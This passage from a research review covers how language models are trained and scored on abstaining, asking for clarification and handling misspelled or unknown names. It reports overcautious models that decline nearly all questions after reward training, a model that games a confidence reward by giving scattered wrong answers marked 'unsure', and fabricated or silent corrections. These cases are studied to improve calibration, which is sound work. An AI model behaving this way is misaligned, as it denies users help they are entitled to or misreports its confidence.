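This can make a model decline other kinds of questions far too often. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B using one set of factual questions. On new questions from that set, the share it answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, largely because the model declined questions it had previously got right.

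A model that learns to decline one kind of question doesn't always decline another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training on 1,000 questions that had caused hallucinations, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that the model had answered correctly. Llama learned to refuse 82% of new cases of one type of hallucination, but the training generalised poorly for another type, whose internal representations varied more. Training on invented names that resemble nothing famous might therefore not prepare a model for "Aviatar".

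*Stick to What You Know* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of nonexistent names. It tests supervised training on a set of questions, 4,144 of which are about invented or real concepts, but these weren't chosen for their similarity to famous names.

### Rewards for right, wrong and missing answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and *r*, a value the researchers varied, for "I don't know".

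If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Answering is therefore better than declining when *q* is above (1 + *r*) / 2. The table shows what two small models did on medical exam questions with four possible answers:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if *q* is above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
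|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, even a random guess among four options did as well as declining, and neither model declined. When the reward was 0.3, Granite declined every question, although it had answered 46.8% correctly before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but these changes are large.

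*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) may explain such a collapse. They used rewards of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so an ideal model would answer when *q* is above λ / (1 + λ). They proved that training instead drives a model towards declining everything under certain conditions. One is that answering every question loses points on average. Another is that the model uses shared settings to decide whether to answer different questions, so losses on hard ones also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

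Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent this. But as the probability of answering approaches zero, both the penalty and the reward have less and less effect.

In their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, though the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In the same way, training on too many hard cases like the hangar question could stop a model from correcting obvious typos.

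A model can also fail to learn to decline because it almost never does so at the start of training. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of a set of maths problems, so there were almost no such replies to reward, and after training it never declined. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, while right ones fell from 46% to 35%. Starting with R-Tuning gave a worse result, 33.7% wrong and 21.3% right, probably because about 60% of its examples were "I don't know".

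### Rewarding accurate confidence

An and Xu had the model answer every question and label each answer "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstention. For each training question, the model wrote ten answers, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. The confidence reward was:

- 1 for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers were in the same group as this one
- 1 for "unsure" if fewer than five were
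- 0 otherwise.

This method added separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. With Llama, it scored slightly lower than R-Tuning on questions like those in training, 74.3 against 79.0. The score combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, the method scored much higher than R-Tuning, 70.8 against 49.5.

When An and Xu removed the accuracy reward in an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, the model abstained from almost everything. It could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

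This method wouldn't discourage a consistent silent correction. If all ten replies to the engineer's question are "James Cameron", the model scores higher with "sure" than with "unsure", because it loses the accuracy reward with either label.

### Rewarding a useful explanation

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help someone who misspelled a name. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say what prevented it from answering. Leaving aside a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

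| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model is certain to answer correctly if the question is answerable. It should then decline if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 67% and it can explain why. If it can't explain why, the threshold rises to 87%.

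About 30% of the reinforcement-learning questions were unanswerable. One example was to find the value of *x*² + *y* when *y* was not defined. After training, the share of unanswerable test questions that the model declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while the share wrongly declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%.

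The penalty for wrongly declining and the first stage of training on supervised examples were both important. Without the penalty, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. Without the supervised stage, it still declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but only 8.5% got a correct explanation.

Liang and colleagues included questions with false premises or missing information but deliberately excluded questions whose meaning is unclear, such as those with a name that could refer to either of two films. Their rewards would also need to change to handle names, because they don't penalize wrong answers. A model could answer about *Avatar* instead of the engineer's platform and lose no points.

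### Training the decision to ask

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, trained a model to choose between answering and asking. To create the training data, they had five different models answer each request and grouped the answers by meaning. They then measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all the answers are in one group and rises as they spread out:

entropy = −sum of (each group's share × the natural logarithm of that share)

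A score of 0.45 or more counted as a sign that the request needed clarification. A single dissenting model was enough, since it gives a score of about 0.50. Another model judged whether the request lacked essential information. The two tests disagreed on 52% of the training examples, and a third model settled those cases.

When a request needed clarification, the system generated three questions and simulated a user's answers. The five models then tried the request again with each answer, and the system kept the question that reduced entropy most. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these examples, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning.

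| Test set | Untrained Llama | CLAIM | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.35% | 81.85% | 61.90% |
| IN3 | 78.70% | 87.04% | 87.96% |
| CLAMBER | 54.87% | 65.18% | 50.00% |

The figures show how often each approach chose correctly between answering and asking. The last column is calculated from the share of requests in each set that needed clarification. On IN3, CLAIM did slightly worse than a program that always asks, so its high score there is weak evidence that it learned when to ask. The gains on the other two sets are better evidence.

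When a question mentions "Aviatar" without context, three of five models might choose *Avatar* and two *The Aviator*. That split has an entropy of 0.67, so CLAIM would be trained to ask. But if none of the five has information about Lufthansa's Aviatar platform, they may all answer "James Cameron". The entropy is then zero, so CLAIM would be trained to answer. If Aviatar doesn't exist and each model makes up a different studio, the entropy is high, but CLAIM can only be trained to ask or answer, not to say that the name is unknown.

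### A reward table for near-miss names

Training a model to handle near-miss names requires a separate reward for each kind of reply. The rewards below are 1 minus the earlier decision rule's penalties for films. Fabrication gets the same reward as a wrong silent correction, since the user may not notice either.

| Reply | User meant the best match | User meant another known thing | User meant nothing the model knows |
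|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | 1 | −19 | −19 |
| Stated correction | 0.8 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Clarifying question | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unknown-name reply | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Fabrication | −19 | −19 | −19 |

With accurate probabilities, these rewards favour the same replies as the decision rule did for the four versions of the Aviatar question.

One wrong value in the scoring can make the model respond the same way every time. Suppose a simulated user answers every clarifying question and the program scores only the final answer. Asking then always leads to a right answer, which scores 1. Even the nearly certain correction about blue-skinned aliens scores only 0.90 on average, so the model learns to ask every time.

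If the program checks only whether a reply is honest, "I don't know of anything called Aviatar" always scores 1, because it is true whatever the user meant. The model then learns to say it to everyone who makes a typo. Even a smaller scoring error, such as giving that reply 0 instead of −2 when the user made a typo, would make it score higher on average than asking what the user meant when the name appears without context. The model would still correct the name when the context pointed clearly to *Avatar*.

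The right reward values could still produce a bad policy. At the start of training, a model that silently corrects the bare name loses an average of 5.67 points each time. The collapse that Che and colleagues observed suggests that such losses could also discourage it from correcting clear typos. To detect this, the developer would need to track how often the model gives each reply in each kind of context, because the average reward also rises when a model avoids mistakes by no longer answering.

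### Deciding outside the model

Another approach is to let the model answer and use a separate program to decide whether to show the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning in Qwen3 14B.

For a required confidence τ, they set the reward at 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above τ. They trained the model with four versions of reinforcement learning. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the original, unchanged model's answers to estimate how likely each was to be right. They calibrated these estimates on another 500 questions, so that answers rated 80% likely to be right, for example, would be right about 80% of the time.

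| Method on TriviaQA | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's own confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions and made fewer errors. The differences between the reinforcement-learning versions varied too much from run to run to show which worked best. One difficulty is that changing τ shifts the reward for every answer by the same amount. If all the sampled replies are answers, their relative scores don't change, so the model learns nothing about when to decline.

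The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. Its average reward there was −0.012, below the zero it would have earned by declining every question. Terven and colleagues had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, so a selector calibrated on film titles might also misjudge software names.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, also separated answering from deciding when to withhold an answer. They trained models only to answer accurately, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A small classifier then used each model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer was right, and the system withheld answers whose estimates fell below an adjustable threshold.

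Zhang and colleagues compared this method with models trained to abstain, setting the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. The method's error rate was on average 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than that of TruthRL, which assigns separate rewards to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. It did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. TruthRL was also hard to adjust. When they changed its reward for abstaining from 0.5 to −0.5 and retrained Qwen3 8B, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered rose only from 76.7% to 79.1%.

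An adjustable threshold would suit near-miss names, because drug names need more caution than film titles. A developer could use the training messages about Aviatar and similar names to train a separate program that estimates how likely it is that the user meant each known thing, or none of them. The decision rule could then use these estimates to choose the reply, giving different weights to mistakes about films and drugs, and the developer could change those weights without retraining. The model would still need examples of every kind of reply, since a program that only withholds answers can't write a clarifying question.

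## How should an assistant's handling of near-miss names be scored?

Most tests of language models record whether the model answered and whether the answer was right. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes five outcomes. If a question has an answer, the model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. If the question has no answer, the model can abstain or wrongly give one. Scoring near-miss names requires more categories, because there are four situations and five kinds of reply.

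### A score sheet with twenty cells

| What the user meant | Silent correction | Stated correction | Clarifying question | Unknown-name reply | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known thing, mistyped | Right | Right | Needless question | Missed typo, unless it suggests the right name | Wrong |
| Either of two known things | Hidden guess | Visible guess | Right | Right if it suggests both | Wrong |
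| An unknown real thing | Hidden over-correction | Visible over-correction | Acceptable if it allows for "neither" | Right, unless it says the thing doesn't exist | Wrong |
| A nonexistent thing | Hidden error | Visible error | Acceptable if it allows for "neither" | Right | Wrong |

A single abstention rate merges most of these cells. Jung and Gonen count suggested corrections and requests for context as abstentions, so a model that always suggests a correction, one that always asks for context, and one that always says the name is unknown would each have an abstention rate of 100%.

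Even with a narrower definition, the abstention rate doesn't show whether a model abstained on the right names. In a set of 1,000 near-miss names, 900 might be typos and 100 might match nothing the assistant knows. One model could say it doesn't know exactly those 100 names, while another says this about 100 of the typos and tries to correct everything else. Both would have an abstention rate of 10%.

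### How the mix of names changes the ranking

The film example uses invented penalties to quantify the difference: 20 for a wrong silent correction, 4 for a wrong stated correction, 0.2 for stating any correction, 1.5 for asking a question, and 3 for replying that a name is unknown when the user made a typo.

Suppose the assistant's best match is right for 98% of the 900 typos. If it corrects every name, it gets 18 typos and all 100 names with no match wrong, for a total of 118 errors. Stating every correction then gives a penalty of 118 × 4 + 1,000 × 0.2, or 672. The table compares this with other fixed policies, and with a test of only invented names.

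| Policy | 900 typos and 100 names with no match | 1,000 invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Always state a correction | 672 | 4,200 |
| Always ask | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always correct silently | 2,360 | 20,000 |
| Always say the name is unknown | 2,700 | 0 |

The policy that does worst on the mixed set gets a perfect score on the invented names. With these error penalties, stating a correction does best when fewer than about 31% of the names have no match. Asking does best between 31% and 50%, and saying that the name is unknown does best above 50%. A benchmark of only invented names, such as PhantomBench, is a good test for fabrication, but a developer who chose a model by that score alone could get one that fails most people who make a typo.

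None of these policies depends on the name. A model that identified the 100 names with no match, called them unknown and stated a correction for the rest would have a total penalty of only 252. The model that called 100 typos unknown instead would have a penalty of 944, despite the same abstention rate.

Tests on real things show how often a model withholds answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks about real entities and checks whether the model's reply fits a description of each one. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave replies that fit 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of its replies and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. The study recommends that models also tell users how to find reliable information when they abstain, but an abstention rate doesn't measure whether they do.

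### Scoring rules that penalise guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compares this to an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. A guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" or asking what the user meant. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

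The researchers propose telling the model in advance how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. As with the similar rewards used in training, answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At a required confidence of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at 90% it loses 9. The researchers want developers to add this rule to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests, since a model that always guesses would still win on the main benchmarks if they stayed the same.

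*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four benchmarks, none of which rewards abstaining. It points out that the harm is greater when developers also train on a benchmark, because the model then learns directly from scores that favour guessing.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model has no search tool, and the instructions say that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is:

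100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that declined every question would score 0. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, because only three scored above zero. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the answers that weren't fully correct. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the highest score in late 2026 was 67, from Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, which got 79% of the questions right. Those figures imply that it got about 12% wrong, which is a hallucination rate above 50%. The lowest hallucination rate was 4%, from Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)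 gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

A hallucination rate calculated this way can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong and declines 9%. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it then gets 80% right by correctly answering some questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, though it makes no new mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate in the company's overall index. With those weights, this improvement would slightly lower the model's overall score. To avoid this, a test should calculate each error rate over a fixed set of questions that doesn't depend on which ones the model gets right.

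### What AA-Omniscience can't show about names

Jackson and colleagues designed their questions to have one right answer and to include all necessary context. When a draft question was ambiguous, their software rewrote or removed it. For example, one draft asked "which case" addressed a point of contract law, and the software changed it to specify a 2020 case from the Privy Council, a British court. Removing ambiguity makes sense for a test of knowledge, but it also removes the situations in which a model should ask what the user meant.

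The test also doesn't deliberately include misspelled names or things that don't exist. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% might still answer "James Cameron" when an engineer asks about Aviatar, because the rate covers clear questions that the model doesn't have the right answer to. Here, the model has the right answer to a question about the film Avatar, which the engineer didn't ask about.

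Useful replies can also get no credit. In one grading example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a famous thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted. "I don't know of anything called Aviatar, but if you mean *Avatar*, James Cameron made it" would probably be graded the same way. The grader also puts requests for more context in that category, so a good clarifying question scores the same as a bare "I don't know".

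OpenAI acknowledges similar limits in its own proposal. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell that the answer is wrong. The same is true of "Who made Aviatar?", so a test of near-miss names has to record what each user meant and show it to the grader but not to the model.

### Why these replies are hard to grade

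**Proving that a name refers to nothing.** A test of invented names needs names that nobody uses, but failing to find a use doesn't prove there is none. Jung and Gonen searched a huge document collection and rejected the candidate names they found there. Of the rejected names, 3,402 appeared exactly once, so a somewhat smaller collection would have let many of them through. A later check of 2,260 names that had passed found that 156 had a variant in the collection, though some variants meant something different. Removing the 156 names hardly changed the results. The problem is probably worse for near-miss names, since companies often choose names that resemble existing words.

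Jung and Gonen compared the name in the question with the name in the reply, which misses any silent correction that keeps the user's spelling. When they looked for larger changes, they found many extraction errors and corrections that the model had openly stated. Silent corrections are easier to detect from the answer itself. If the test asks who made something, and each possible meaning has a different maker, "James Cameron" shows that the model answered about *Avatar* even if the reply says "Aviatar" throughout. A question about whether the film won an Oscar wouldn't work, because both *Avatar* and *The Aviator* won Oscars.

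Graders often have instructions to ignore small spelling differences. Jackson and colleagues tell theirs to accept "Hyong Won Chong" for "Hyung Won Chung", which is reasonable when the model clearly has the right person. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks answers against Wikipedia and marks the words that are probably hallucinated. The program has instructions to give a low hallucination score when a name in the answer differs by a few letters from one in the question and is probably a typo, as with "Stoveren" and "Staveren". If Wikipedia has no page with the exact name, the program retrieves up to two pages that the site suggests instead. A grader like this could check an answer about Aviatar against the page for *Avatar* and find nothing wrong, which would repeat the model's mistake.

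The model that judged replies for Jung and Gonen also counts a suggestion that the user made a typo as abstention, without checking whether the suggested name makes sense. "You may mean *Avatar*" and "You may mean *Casablanca*" would both count.

People and models can agree fairly well on whether a reply abstains, but they agree less on how it does so. Jung and Gonen asked three people to sort 120 replies into six types, including uncertainty, a suggested alternative and a request for context. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.41 between two people and 0.42 between a person and the judge model, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

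Part of the difficulty is that each reply could have only one label. A reply that says the name is unknown and suggests *Avatar* fits two of the types. A grader could instead answer a few separate questions:

- Which thing is the answer about?
- Does the reply name that thing?
- Does it say that the typed name is unknown?
- Does it say that no such thing exists?
- Does it ask the user what they meant?

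A program can use those answers to choose the score sheet column, and a mixed reply no longer forces an arbitrary choice. People should still check a sample, because models can disagree badly even on apparently simple checks. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had several models check whether test questions met a set of criteria. Agreement between some pairs was as low as 0.061. On one of the two question sets, models approved 91.0% of their own questions but 82.1% of those from other models. The researchers kept only questions that every model approved.

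A grader can't tell whether a clarifying question helped until the user replies. A test can use another model as a simulated user, which is told what the user meant and briefly answers whatever the assistant asks. The grader then scores the assistant's final answer and subtracts a penalty for the extra turn. Suppose the simulated user plays an engineer asking about hangar software, and the assistant asks, "Do you mean *Avatar* or *The Aviator*?" The simulated user should say "Neither, it's our hangar software" rather than pick a film to be agreeable. Because a simulated user never gets impatient, the developer has to estimate the penalty from real users.

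### A test made of matched names

Muhamed and colleagues' method is a good starting point, though they tested how models handle flawed documents, not names. They began with questions that all the leading models in their study could answer, then changed the question or its source text. Small changes left the question answerable, while larger ones meant the model should refuse. This let them measure both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time on one set, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

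A test of near-miss names could start with 500 famous things that the model describes correctly when their names are spelled right. For each one, the developer would choose three strings at the same edit distance from the famous name: a likely typo, the name of an obscure real thing, and an invented name that returns no search results. Each string would appear in two messages, one with enough context to make clear what the user meant and one with only the question.

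| String one letter from "Avatar" | Message with context | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Avatsr, a slip to a neighbouring key | "Who made Avatsr, with the blue aliens?" | "James Cameron made *Avatar*." |
| Aviatar, a real platform | "Who makes Aviatar, our hangar software?" | "Lufthansa Technik", or an unknown-name reply |
| Avaktar, if searches find no use of it | "Who made Avaktar, the board game on this joke poster?" | An unknown-name reply |

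All three strings are equally close to the famous name, so a model can't score well just by correcting everything one letter away from a familiar name. The three groups should also look equally natural, as they should in training data.

The developer should score replies to the bare question "Who made Aviatar?" separately. A stated correction is reasonable here because nothing in the question suggests hangar software, even though the correction is wrong for the engineer. The developer can average each reply's score over a realistic mix of meanings. The developer can also compare these replies with those to the longer messages, since a model that answers "James Cameron" both times the engineer asks isn't using context.

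With three strings and two messages for each famous thing, the test has 3,000 messages. Adding one correctly spelled question about each famous thing brings the total to 3,500. The main results would be separate error rates:

| Error | Messages it covers | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-correction | Obscure real names, with context | The answer is about the famous thing, with silent and stated corrections reported separately |
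| Needless question | Typos with context, and correctly spelled famous names | The reply asks which thing the user meant |
| Wrongful denial | Obscure real names and correctly spelled famous names | The reply says that the thing doesn't exist |
| Fabrication | All messages | The reply invents details about the thing |
| Missed typo | Typos with context | The reply says the name is unknown and doesn't suggest the right one |

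Each rate covers a fixed set of messages, so answering more questions correctly can't make an assistant look worse. A developer can weight the rates to match a particular product. A film guide may get mostly typos, while an assistant for engineers may get many obscure product names. The results should cover the assistant with and without web search.

The invented names need to be replaced regularly. Once a test is public, its names are on the web, where a search tool can find them and developers may collect them as training text. Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of their questions for a similar reason. Since a program can generate and check new names, a developer could use a new set for each round of testing.

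With 500 messages in a group, a measured error rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to compare most models but not to justify silent corrections. For a film question, silent corrections are better under the invented penalties only if fewer than one in 80 is wrong. To show that with 95% confidence, a model would need to make about 240 silent corrections in a row without an error. For drug doses, where the limit was one error in 4,000, it would need about 12,000. A developer who can't run a test that large has no good evidence that silent corrections of drug names are safe, and shouldn't allow them.
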